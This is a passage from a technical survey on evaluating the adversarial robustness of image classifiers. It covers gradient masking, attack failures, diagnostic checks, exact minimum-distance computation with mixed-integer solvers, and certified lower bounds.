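Gradient masking also explains much of the disagreement between ℓ2 attacks on the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, ran many attacks on it and on a plain network. These were the median ℓ2 distances, with failures counted as infinite:

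| Attack | Plain network | ℓ∞-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Random Gaussian noise | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| DeepFool | 1.2 | 9.0 |
| Basic Iterative Method, a form of PGD | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| Boundary Attack | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Smallest result for each image | 1.1 | 1.4 |

On the ℓ∞-trained network, DeepFool did worse than random noise. The Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients, found perturbations almost as small as on the plain network. The paper that introduced the ℓ∞-trained network had reported a median perturbation size above 5.

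Most MNIST pixels are almost pure black or white, so a network can resist small changes to every pixel by rounding each one. Schott and colleagues built a network that does this explicitly, with a threshold of 0.5. Its median ℓ∞ distance was 0.34, the same as for the ℓ∞-trained network and about four times that of the plain one. But at a budget of 0.3, its accuracy was 64%, compared with 88% for the ℓ∞-trained network.

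Rounding protects against ℓ∞ perturbations much better than against ℓ2 perturbations. Raising all 784 pixels of a black image by 0.3 gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length 8.4, but rounding removes it. Raising eight pixels by 0.5 turns them white, with an ℓ2 length of only 0.5 × √8 ≈ 1.4. If those eight pixels are enough to change the class, the network is fragile in ℓ2. An attack cannot find them from the gradient at the original image, which is zero because a small change to any pixel has no effect.

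With an approximate gradient for the rounding step, DeepFool reached a median ℓ2 distance of 1.0 on the rounding network, close to the 0.9 reached by all attacks combined. The similar ℓ∞ results make learned thresholds a likely explanation for the ℓ∞-trained network too, although they are not direct evidence about its weights. CIFAR-10 pixels take values across the whole range, so rounding them would discard far more information than rounding MNIST pixels. This may be one reason why attacks agree better on CIFAR-10.

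As the later FAB results showed, even the smallest distances from all these attacks were too large for many images.

### Local minima and the wrong class

An attack may follow accurate gradients to a part of the boundary that isn't the nearest. Suppose the predicted class beats class A by 2 logits and class B by 3, and the gradients of these differences have lengths 1 and 3. Under a linear approximation, the boundary with A is at distance 2 and the boundary with B is at distance 1. An attack that follows the highest wrong logit moves toward A, although B is closer. DeepFool and FAB compare the estimated distances and would choose B, but these estimates can also rank the classes wrongly. Running a separate attack for every wrong class avoids the choice but takes nine times as much computation on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Random restarts help when an attack on one class gets stuck in a local minimum.

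Defences that reject suspicious images can cause a similar problem. One such defence treats rejection as an extra class, and PGD sometimes got stuck in that class without fooling the classifier. When Pintor and colleagues changed the loss to avoid the rejection class and increased the number of steps, accuracy under attack fell from 75% to 3%.

Even with a perfect optimiser, an attack can fail if the best value of its loss does not correspond to a misclassified image. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, studied 13 defences from leading conferences. They found such losses in several and circumvented all 13. Nearly all the original papers had tried adaptive attacks, which are designed for a specific defence, but many had reused an attack designed for an older one. The new attacks needed no new techniques, only a better choice of loss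 and optimiser for each defence. No single attack would have worked on all 13, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

### Step sizes and too few iterations

An attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.002 per step can change it by at most 0.02 in ten steps, so it cannot use the full ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. Larger steps reach the limit sooner but can jump over narrow regions where the class changes.

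One defence, which trains several networks to make different predictions, had 48% robust accuracy under ten steps of PGD. Pintor and colleagues reduced this to 0% with 100 steps. In another evaluation, PGD took tiny steps because their size was proportional to a very small gradient. Rescaling the gradient to a standard length and doubling the number of steps from 50 to 100 lowered accuracy from 77% to 1%.

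Adversarially trained networks can also have this problem. When *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) increased the number of attack steps from 10 to 500, the accuracy of networks trained with two earlier methods, MART and UIAT, fell sharply.

The usual remedy is to run the attack for more steps until the perturbation it finds stops shrinking. That perturbation can still be much larger than the minimum, as with Carlini-Wagner on the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network.

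### Software errors

Pintor and colleagues found a bug in the PGD code of four popular libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks). The code returned the last point of the search, even if the model classified that point correctly and had misclassified an earlier one. In the k-Winners-Take-All evaluation, the bug discarded successful perturbations for 23% of the images.

Other errors come from the code around the attack. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, found an evaluation in which the model's batch normalisation layers kept updating their statistics, so the model changed during the attack. Holding these statistics constant and increasing the PGD steps from 20 to 75 lowered robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

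In another evaluation, the attack tried to move each image away from its predicted label instead of its true label. If the network had already misclassified an image, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake, which raised the measured accuracy. But the predicted label is the right one to use when measuring the distance to the boundary.

A bug can also make an attack look too strong. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, corrected such a bug in an earlier version of their report. Their attack ran in several stages and measured each stage's perturbation from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so the total perturbation could be many times larger than the budget. They now save the final images and check them with a separate script.

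### Whether these failures persist

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that by March 2025, later attacks had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. More recent evaluations still make some of the same mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues re-examined a defence that adds noise to copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. The combining rule, CrossMax, masks gradients. The table shows how the defence's CIFAR-10 accuracy fell as they improved the attack, using 100 test images and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. From the third row on, each attack builds on the one in the row above.

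| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Search on a copy that averages predictions instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% |
| Average gradients over the model's randomness | 27.5% |
| More steps and averaging, and a different loss | 11.3% |

All these techniques existed before the defence did. The largest drop came from removing CrossMax during the search.

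Diffusion models have caused similar problems. DiffPure adds noise to an image, then removes the noise with a diffusion model before classification. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that the original evaluation, which used AutoAttack with estimated gradients, gave 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Two re-evaluations lowered this to 46.84% and 45.83%. The first recommended PGD with full gradients, averaged over the model's randomness.

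*AMRM-Pure* (July 2026) acknowledges that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defences and that PGD with averaging works better. It still uses AutoAttack, now with full gradients, to keep its results comparable with those for adversarially trained networks.

All these figures are for fixed budgets, but the same masked gradients would make a minimum-norm attack return distances that are too large.

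### Diagnostic tests

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of obfuscated gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Attacks without access to gradients do better than attacks with access.
- Attacks with no limit on perturbation size do not always succeed.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

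The ℓ∞-trained MNIST network clearly shows the second sign. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) gives an example of the third, in which an iterative attack left a classifier of ballot images with 16% accuracy even when the attack could change every pixel by any amount. But gradients can be obfuscated without these signs, as *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) points out.

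Pintor and colleagues turned common failures into six automatic checks:

| Check | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or causes an error | Approximate the gradient of the faulty component |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by 10% or more on average within an ℓ2 radius of 0.001 | Average over random draws |
| Silent success | The search finds an adversarial example but returns a correctly classified point | Return the best point found |
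| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps still produce at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Change the step size or take more steps |
| Transfer failure | The perturbation fools a simplified model but not the real one | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no size limit | Change the loss |

They also ran APGD on six published robust models with no limit on perturbation size. It failed on two to ten of the ten images tested per model, depending on the model and the loss. An unlimited perturbation can turn any image into one from another class, so the search must have gotten stuck in these cases. This test does not measure how much a better attack would lower the models' reported accuracy.

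Zimmermann and colleagues test the attack directly by planting adversarial examples for it to find. For each image, the test works as follows:

1. Sample some points well inside the budget ε and at least one point exactly at distance ε.
2. Keep all the network's layers except the last, and train a new last layer to separate the inner points from those at distance ε.
3. Check that the new network separates them perfectly. Each point at distance ε is then an adversarial example for the original image.
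4. Run the attack on the new network and record whether it finds an adversarial example within ε.

The test scales the new last layer's outputs to match the range of the original logits, so that an attack that fails because of very large logits should also fail the test. A random search with about the same number of queries as the attack shows how hard the test is. If random search succeeds almost as often as the attack, passing the test is only weak evidence that the attack works well.

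Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 defences that stronger attacks had broken. They required a success rate of at least 95%, and 11 of the 13 evaluations failed. The evaluation with the batch normalisation bug found only 4% of the planted examples. One of the two that passed was the evaluation that used predicted labels, a mistake the test could not catch because the new network always classifies the original image correctly. For the other, the test was too easy, and random search succeeded more than 75% of the time.

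Making the planted examples harder to find can reveal differences between attacks. On one defence, accuracy was 32.32% under PGD, 8.16% under APGD and 0.71% under FAB. As the new decision boundary moved closer to the planted examples, PGD and APGD missed more of them, while FAB still found them all. When Zhang and colleagues ran the test on the defence with CrossMax, AutoAttack found the planted examples for only 60% of images.

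Four of the improved attacks broke the real defence despite failing the test, but their failures suggest that even stronger attacks may exist.

Passing all six of Pintor and colleagues' checks is weaker evidence than failing one. In the one-pixel example, the class changes between 0.2 and 0.4 and again above 0.6. An attack that settles just above 0.6 can have a useful gradient, stable predictions, a converged search and a valid adversarial example. It can pass all six checks even though its distance is about three times the minimum.

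The planted-example test has a similar limitation, because it checks only whether an attack can find some class-changing perturbation within ε, not whether it finds the smallest one. An attack that returns a perturbation of length ε passes even if another of length ε/2 exists. The test also replaces the last layer, which changes the decision boundary, so success on the new network does not guarantee success on the original. Proving that an attack distance is minimal requires showing that no smaller perturbation changes the original network's prediction.

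## Computing the exact distance on small networks

For a small ReLU network, a solver can find the smallest class-changing perturbation and prove that no smaller one exists, up to numerical tolerance. Deciding whether any perturbation within a given distance changes the class is NP-complete, so exact distances have been computed mainly for networks far smaller than those in ordinary use. On these small networks, researchers can measure directly how far an attack's result exceeds the true minimum, instead of inferring the excess from disagreements between attacks.

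### From a network to a mixed-integer program

A linear program minimises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. A mixed-integer program also requires some variables to be whole numbers. Everything in a ReLU network is linear except the ReLUs, and each ReLU is either on or off. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) therefore gives each ReLU a binary variable a, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off.

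Suppose a unit's input z always lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. Its output y = max(z, 0) then satisfies four inequalities:

$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge z,\qquad y\le u\,a,\qquad y\le z-l\,(1-a).$$

If a = 0, the first and third inequalities force y to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. The fourth becomes y ≤ z − l, which holds because z is never below l. If a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. The third becomes y ≤ u, which holds because z is never above u. The four inequalities therefore allow exactly the points on the ReLU's graph.

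The program minimises the size of the perturbation. For ℓ∞, it adds one variable e, requires the change in every pixel value to lie between −e and e, and minimises e. For ℓ1, it adds one such variable per pixel value and minimises their sum. The ℓ2 norm needs no extra variables, but its objective is a sum of squares, so the solver has to handle quadratic functions. The last constraint requires some wrong class's logit to be at least as large as the original class's. The solver can treat each wrong class separately and keep the smallest result, or use a few more binary variables to pick out the largest wrong logit.

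### A network solved by hand

The one-pixel example from the Carlini-Wagner attack is small enough to solve on paper. The pixel starts at 0 and has new value t, and the class changes when t is between 0.2 and 0.4 or above 0.6. A network with two ReLUs and a direct connection from input to output produces exactly that margin:

$$m(t)=0.2-t+2\max(t-0.3,\,0)-2\max(t-0.5,\,0).$$

Call the two ReLU outputs y₁ and y₂. Since t lies between 0 and 1, the first unit's input lies between −0.3 and 0.7 and the second's between −0.5 and 0.5. The program minimises t subject to 0.2 − t + 2y₁ − 2y₂ ≤ 0 and the four inequalities for each unit. Two binary variables allow four on-off patterns:

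| a₁ | a₂ | Possible t | Margin | Smallest class-changing t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.3 | 0.2 − t | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 to 0.5 | t − 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.6 − t | 0.6 |
| 0 | 1 | None | – | – |

The boundary distance is 0.2. Gradient descent with a badly chosen constant ended at 0.64 on the same example.

With 100 binary variables, there are too many patterns to list, so solvers use branch and bound. They first let each binary variable take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear program. In the example, the second unit's last two inequalities become y₂ ≤ 0.5a₂ and y₂ ≤ t − 0.5a₂. Adding them gives y₂ ≤ t/2. Since y₁ is at least 0, the margin is at least 0.2 − 2t, which proves that no class-changing perturbation is smaller than 0.1. This lower bound, obtained before any branching, is half the true distance.

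The relaxed solution has a₂ = 0.1, which is neither on nor off, so the solver branches on a₂. With a₂ = 0, the minimum is t = 0.2, and a real perturbation of that size changes the class. With a₂ = 1, t must be at least 0.6, so the solver can discard that branch without branching on a₁ and finish after three linear programs.

### Removing binary variables

A unit whose input cannot change sign needs no binary variable. If u ≤ 0, the output is always 0, and if l ≥ 0, the output always equals the input. Good bounds on each unit's input therefore reduce the number of binary variables and tighten the relaxation for the remaining units.

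An attack's result can narrow the range the solver has to search. If an attack has already found a class-changing perturbation of size 0.64 in the example, the solver only needs to consider t up to 0.64. The second unit's input then lies between −0.5 and 0.14, and the first relaxed problem gives a lower bound of 0.139 instead of 0.1. If the attack had found one of size 0.25, both units would be off throughout the remaining range, so no binary variables would be left and a single linear program would return 0.2.

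In a deeper network, interval arithmetic computes each unit's range from the ranges in the previous layer, as if those values could vary independently. If two units both range from 0 to 1, a later unit with input 2y₁ − y₂ gets the range −1 to 2. But if the two units are always equal, the real range is 0 to 1 and the later unit is always on. A linear program over all the earlier layers can catch such dependencies, but it takes longer. Tjeng and colleagues' program, MIPVerify, uses interval arithmetic first, then linear programs only for units that are still undecided.

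Tjeng and colleagues tested these ideas on an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, checking for each image whether a perturbation within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 could change the class. This took 3.5 seconds on average. The average rose to 58 seconds when the bounds covered all possible images instead of only those within the radius, and to 77 minutes when they replaced each unit's separate l and u with a single symmetric bound.

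The number of undecided ReLUs predicts the running time much better than the size of the network. The network in that test had been trained for provable robustness, and on average only 121 of its ReLUs were undecided. A PGD-trained network with the same architecture had 546 undecided ReLUs and took 136 seconds per image. Tjeng and colleagues also handled a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs, of which about 1,900 were undecided, and reached their 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of images.

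However, those were yes-or-no questions at a preset radius. Finding the minimum requires searching at least as far as the boundary, and a larger region leaves more units undecided. Tjeng and colleagues tested minimal perturbations on much smaller MNIST networks, with two or three hidden layers of 20 units. On these, MIPVerify was 100 to 1,000 times faster than the published times for Reluplex, the earlier exact program by Katz and colleagues.

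### Finding the minimum with yes-or-no queries

Reluplex extends the simplex method for linear programs to networks with ReLUs. Given an image and a radius, it either returns a class-changing perturbation within the radius or proves that none exists. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) used Reluplex to find the minimal distance by bisecting on the radius. The procedure is the same as bisection with PGD, except that Reluplex fails to find a perturbation only when none exists, so the minimum always lies inside the interval.

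In the one-pixel example, the search could start from the attack result of 0.64. A query at 0.32 finds a perturbation and a query at 0.16 proves that none exists, so the minimum lies between 0.16 and 0.32. Ten queries narrow the interval to less than 0.001, the precision that Carlini and colleagues used. Starting from a good attack result reduces the number of queries, each of which can take hours.

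The original Reluplex program handled only ℓ∞. Carlini and colleagues added ℓ1 by writing each absolute value as |x| = max(2x, 0) − x. This adds one ReLU for each of the 784 pixels, so the ℓ1 runs usually took longer.

The experiments used a small MNIST network with 24 units per hidden layer, about 20,000 weights and 97% accuracy, and an adversarially trained version of it. Ten test images, each with nine wrong classes as targets, gave 90 runs for each network and norm. Each run applied the Carlini-Wagner attack and then Reluplex. The table covers only the runs that finished.

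| Network and norm | Runs finished | Mean attack distance | Mean proved minimum | Mean improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Plain, ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The last column seems to measure the improvement as a share of the attack's distance. An 11.6% improvement then means the attack's distance was about 13% above the minimum, which agrees with the paper's conclusion that the attack came within 6.6% to 13% of the optimum. The column also averages the percentages of individual runs, so one bad result at a small distance can raise the average a lot. In the six ℓ1 runs on the plain network, the average improvement was 34.9%, although the mean attack distance was only 12% above the mean minimum. Carlini and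 colleagues set that row aside because it has so few runs.

Of the 360 runs, 171 timed out. The finished runs had smaller attack distances on average in all four settings, so they were not a random sample. For the plain network in ℓ∞, the mean attack distance was 0.042 in the finished runs and about 0.08 in the others. The experiment therefore shows little about how much the attack overestimates the distance for the images farthest from the boundary.

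Some individual errors were much larger than the average. In many runs, the proved minimum was 30 or 40% smaller than the attack's result, so the attack overestimated the minimum by 43 to 67%. Carlini and colleagues traced these cases to local minima. Gradient descent found the true minimal example if they first moved the image a small step toward it, but small random steps did not help much. The errors also clustered by image. For one image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the proved ℓ∞ minima were 21 to 47% smaller than the attack's results, depending on the target class. When an error affects most of the nine target classes, taking the smallest of the nine results does not remove it.

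The attack did much better at comparing the two networks. On the 35 ℓ∞ runs that finished for both, adversarial training raised the mean exact minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The mean attack distance rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. Because the attack overshot by a similar percentage on both networks, the errors nearly cancelled in the ratio. In seven of the 35 runs, the exact minimum was smaller on the adversarially trained network, by 12.8% on average.

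### Perturbations that PGD missed

An exact solver can also count the images on which a fixed-budget attack fails even though an adversarial example exists within the budget. Tjeng and colleagues compared MIPVerify with PGD on four MNIST networks of one architecture, each trained for provable robustness at its own ℓ∞ radius. MIPVerify determined whether such an example existed for every test image. Adversarial error includes images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation, but the last column excludes them.

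| Radius | Adversarial error under PGD | Exact adversarial error | Share of vulnerable images that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

At a radius of 0.4, PGD missed more than 40% of the images that were correctly classified but vulnerable. It used a single random start per image, so restarts would probably have found some of them. MIPVerify also found more adversarial examples than PGD on both CIFAR-10 networks, but by smaller margins. At a radius of 2/255, for example, PGD gave an adversarial error of 48.23%, while the true value lay between 49.84% and 50.20%.

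PGD rarely missed perturbations when the boundary was close, but its success rate fell sharply as the boundary distance approached the radius. Tjeng and colleagues explain that PGD succeeds only if it starts at a point from which the gradient leads to an adversarial example. There are few such points if the boundary only just enters the allowed region. This makes the false failures in a bisection with PGD more likely, because the search tests radii just above the boundary distance as the interval narrows.

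### Attack pools compared with exact distances

Marro and Lombardi ran a much larger comparison in 2023, using the ℓ∞ norm. They took about 2,300 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, spread evenly over the classes. After dropping images on which the solver crashed, they had 2,241 for MNIST and 2,269 for CIFAR-10.

For each dataset they used three architectures and trained each with ordinary training, adversarial training, and what they call ReLU training. Adversarial training used PGD at a radius of 0.05 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. ReLU training adds a penalty during adversarial training to encourage each ReLU to stay on or off near the training images, then removes weights and ReLUs that matter little. Both steps make the network easier for the solver to handle.

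Each image then went through the following steps:

1. Run six attacks: the Basic Iterative Method (BIM), Brendel-Bethge, Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool, the fast gradient sign method and PGD. Also add uniform random noise of various sizes.
2. Keep the smallest class-changing perturbation that any of them found. Attacks with a fixed budget search for the smallest radius at which they succeed.
3. Give this distance, enlarged by at least 5%, to MIPVerify as an upper limit on its search.
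4. Let MIPVerify look for the proved minimum for up to two hours.

The project used about 45,000 core-hours. Marro and Lombardi dropped every image for which the solver did not prove a minimum, on average 11.95% for MNIST and 16.30% for CIFAR-10. On the remaining images, the pool's mean excess was 4.09% for MNIST and 2.21% for CIFAR-10. No attack found a distance below the solver's minimum, as must be the case if both programs work correctly.

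The excess varied with the network and the training method:

| Network | Parameters | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | ReLU training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 79,510 | 1.51% | 2.48% | 2.14% |
| MNIST B | 2,674 | 3.38% | 4.34% | 4.80% |
| MNIST C | 3,098 | 4.52% | 8.76% | 4.84% |
| CIFAR-10 A | 18,234 | 1.62% | 4.42% | 0.26% |
| CIFAR-10 B | 11,330 | 1.44% | 3.17% | 1.38% |
| CIFAR-10 C | 1,922 | 2.11% | 3.10% | 2.35% |

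Adversarial training increased the excess for all six architectures, so a comparison based on the pool would overstate its benefit by roughly 4% for MNIST C and by less for the others.

The individual attacks were much less accurate than the pool. In the next table, R² is the share of the variation in the true distances explained by a linear fit on the attack distances.

| Attack | Excess, MNIST | Excess, CIFAR-10 | Within 1/255 of the minimum, CIFAR-10 | R², CIFAR-10 |
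|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 10.9% | 20.0% | 80.3% | 0.934 |
| PGD | 11.0% | 19.4% | 77.2% | 0.952 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 17.5% | 10.7% | 90.1% | 0.926 |
| Brendel-Bethge | 18.5% | 509% | 42.7% | 0.174 |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% | 95.1% | 0.989 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 44.4% | 31.8% | 69.2% | 0.847 |
| Uniform noise | 414% | 1,207% | 2.5% | 0.910 |
| Pool | 4.1% | 2.2% | 98.4% | 0.997 |

An attack can contribute more to a pool than its average performance suggests. Brendel-Bethge ranked fourth on MNIST by average performance, but removing it raised the pool's excess from 4.1% to 6.8%, more than removing any other attack did. On CIFAR-10, removing DeepFool had the largest effect. Removing the fast gradient sign method and the noise had no effect on either dataset.

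More computation did not always help. Marro and Lombardi also ran a faster version of the pool, which took about eight hours on a desktop computer. Its excess was slightly higher than the slower version's on MNIST, at 4.65%, but slightly lower on CIFAR-10, at 2.04%. Brendel-Bethge's own excess on CIFAR-10 was 509% in the slower version and 51% in the faster one. The slower version used a learning rate 100 times smaller for this attack, and 5,000 small steps may not have been enough to get close to the original image.

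Marro and Lombardi released the adversarial examples from the attacks and MIPVerify as a dataset, UG100. It covers 18 networks and about 40,000 image-network pairs, with a proved minimum distance for roughly 35,000 of them. Researchers can use these distances to score a new attack, whereas *AttackBench* scores attacks against the best results of other attacks.

### How far the small errors carry

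These results support only the conclusion that, on small, shallow networks with modest adversarial training, a varied pool of attacks usually comes within a few percent of the ℓ∞ boundary distance. Several features of the experiment make it risky to expect the same elsewhere.

The networks had between about 2,000 and 80,000 parameters, and all but one architecture had a single hidden layer. The best CIFAR-10 accuracy was 55.8%, and with ReLU training it was at most 37.3%. DeepFool overestimated the exact distance by only 6.1% on CIFAR-10, whereas its ℓ2 distances on a ResNet-18 were far too large. This suggests that the small networks were unusually easy to attack. The two results use different norms and are not directly comparable, but DeepFool works well on nearly linear networks in any norm.

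The MNIST networks are also a mild test, because their adversarial training used a radius of only 0.05. The ℓ∞-trained MNIST network on which attacks disagreed widely was trained to withstand perturbations of about 0.3. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD missed a growing share of vulnerable images as the training radius rose from 0.1 to 0.4. An excess of 4% at 0.05 is therefore weak evidence about networks trained at 0.3.

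However, the pool of attacks was not especially strong by current standards. It included neither FAB nor APGD, and a pool of newer attacks might find perturbations closer to the minimum on the same networks.

The unsolved images are a further weakness. The averages of 11.95% and 16.30% hide large differences between networks. On CIFAR-10 B with ordinary training, the solver proved a minimum for only 56.3% of the images. The pool's excess on those was 1.44%, but if it were 10% on the rest, the overall excess would be 5.2%. The real value is unknown, but the unsolved images may well be harder for attacks too. In Carlini and colleagues' experiment, the unfinished runs had larger attack distances. A solver that runs out of time still has a proved lower bound, so reporting these bounds would at least have limited how large the missing errors could be.

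Marro and Lombardi also report that the pool came within 1/255 (one 8-bit step) of the minimum for 79.8% of MNIST images and 98.4% of CIFAR-10 images. This is a weak criterion when the distance is only a few 255ths. If the boundary is at 2/255, a result of 2.9/255 meets the criterion with an excess of 45%. The fast gradient sign method met it for 69.2% of CIFAR-10 images even though its mean excess was 31.8%. The criterion can also reverse a ranking. The pool's excess was smaller on the adversarially trained MNIST A than on the ordinary MNIST B (2.48% compared with 3.38%), but fewer of its results were within 1/255 (81.4% compared with 97.4%). This is probably because adversarial training moved the boundary farther away, so the same percentage error was larger in absolute terms.

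The pool's R² averaged 0.992 on MNIST and 0.997 on CIFAR-10. A high R² means that the error is predictable, but the error can still be large. An attack that always returned twice the true distance would have an R² of 1 and an excess of 100%. Uniform noise behaved similarly on CIFAR-10, with perturbations about 13 times the minimum and an R² of 0.910.

Because the error is predictable, Marro and Lombardi tried to correct it. For each network, they fitted a line that should lie below the true distance for 99% of images, then tested it on held-out images. With the slower pool, about 1% of the true distances fell below the line on every network, as intended. With the faster pool, the share was 4.1% on one CIFAR-10 network. Fitting the line requires exact distances from the same network. The pool's excess ranged from 0.26% to 8.76% over the 18 networks, so a line fitted on one network may be wrong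 for another. The correction is also statistical, so it doesn't guarantee a bound for any single image.

### Exact distances since 2024

Verification programs have become faster since these experiments. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) notes that one of them, α,β-CROWN, won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2025. Most of them give only a yes-or-no answer to each query, so finding a distance still takes repeated queries. MarabouOpt instead minimises the perturbation directly, and it solves more cases than MIPVerify on some benchmarks.

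In July 2025, Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, located the ℓ∞ boundary distance for 2,301 combinations of image and network, using 12 fully connected MNIST networks with ordinary training. They tested radii from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002, running two queries at a time. If the query at the larger radius proved that no perturbation changes the class, they stopped the one at the smaller radius because it was no longer needed. On the training images, the search took about 12 queries and three and a half hours of processor time per combination. It narrowed the distance to a single 0.002 step for all but 61 combinations.

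A step of 0.002 is coarse for measuring how far an attack's distance exceeds the true minimum. The mean minimum in the finished ℓ∞ runs on Carlini and colleagues' plain network was 0.038, so the step is about 5% of that and could hide an error as small as the one Marro and Lombardi found. A finer step would take only a few more queries per image, but queries near the boundary tend to be slower.

Exact distances remain difficult to compute on CIFAR-10. Bosman and colleagues also tried convolutional networks and found that complete verification required too much computation to give dependable distances there. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) likewise reports that exact programs scale poorly to deep networks because their running time grows exponentially. The problem also arises with other norms. *FocusBranch* (November 2026), a verifier for ℓ0 perturbations,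 was tested on ten images with a CIFAR-10 network of 4,852 neurons. At an ℓ0 budget of 3, five images were left to verify, and it proved four of them robust in about five minutes each.

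## Certified lower bounds when exact solution is out of reach

When an exact solver runs out of time, other methods can often still prove that no perturbation below a certain size changes the class. That size is a certified lower bound on the boundary distance. Together with an attack distance for the same network, image and norm, it encloses the true value:

$$d_{\text{cert}}\le d^*(x)\le d_{\text{attack}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{excess}\le\frac{d_{\text{attack}}}{d_{\text{cert}}}-1 .$$

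If an attack returns 0.12 and the certified bound is 0.10, the attack distance is at most 20% too large, however the attack works.

A wide bracket is harder to interpret because the ratio of its bounds doesn't show which one is loose. In the one-pixel example, where the boundary distance is 0.2, the first linear relaxation proved a lower bound of 0.1. If an attack returns 0.2, the ratio is 2, so the bracket allows the attack's result to exceed the minimum by up to 100%, even though the attack has found the exact minimum and the whole gap comes from the lower bound. If a better method proves 0.2 and a worse attack returns just under 0.4, the ratio is again about 2, but the whole gap comes from the attack.

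### Dividing the margin by a Lipschitz constant

A function's Lipschitz constant limits how fast it can change. If the logit margin is 1.4 and cannot fall by more than 2.8 per unit of distance, no perturbation shorter than 0.5 can bring it to zero. For a linear classifier, this calculation is the exact formula given at the beginning. In a deep network the slope varies from place to place, so the bound has to use the steepest slope.

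Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the bound for a region of radius R around the image. With c the predicted class and k any other class,

$$d_p^*(x)\ \ge\ \min_{k\ne c}\ \min\!\left(\frac{f_c(x)-f_k(x)}{L_k},\,R\right),\qquad L_k=\max_{\|x'-x\|_p\le R}\|\nabla (f_c-f_k)(x')\|_q .$$

The bound cannot exceed R, because L_k applies only to slopes inside the region. At the kinks of a ReLU network, where the gradient does not exist, directional derivatives replace it.

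The hard part is finding L_k. In the one-pixel network the margin always has slope 1 or −1, so the constant is 1 and the bound is 0.2/1 = 0.2, which is exact. A cruder calculation adds the weights without checking which units can be on together. It gives a constant of 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 and a bound of only 0.2/5 = 0.04. Multiplying the constants of successive layers similarly loses information, as *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) explains.

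*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) computes the constant exactly with a mixed-integer program and proves that even approximating it is hard. An exact constant can still give a loose lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary, because the network's slope may be steepest far from the shortest path to that boundary.

### Relaxing the ReLUs

The exact solvers' linear relaxation lets each ReLU's on-off variable take any value between 0 and 1. For a unit whose input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, this allows every output y that satisfies

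$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge z,\qquad y\le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

If a unit's input z can range from −1 to 1, the relaxed unit can output anything from 0 to 0.5 at z = 0, where the real output is 0. If the margin stays positive for every output the relaxation allows, no perturbation in the region changes the class. If the relaxed margin becomes negative, the result is inconclusive.

Solving a linear program over all these inequalities is slow for large networks. Bound propagation keeps only one lower and one upper line per unit. It works back from the margin through the layers, replacing each unit with whichever line gives the smaller margin. The result is a linear lower bound on the margin as a function of the pixels. Within radius ε, that bound can fall by at most ε times the dual norm of its weights. CROWN, a widely used version, sets the slope of each unit's lower line separately.

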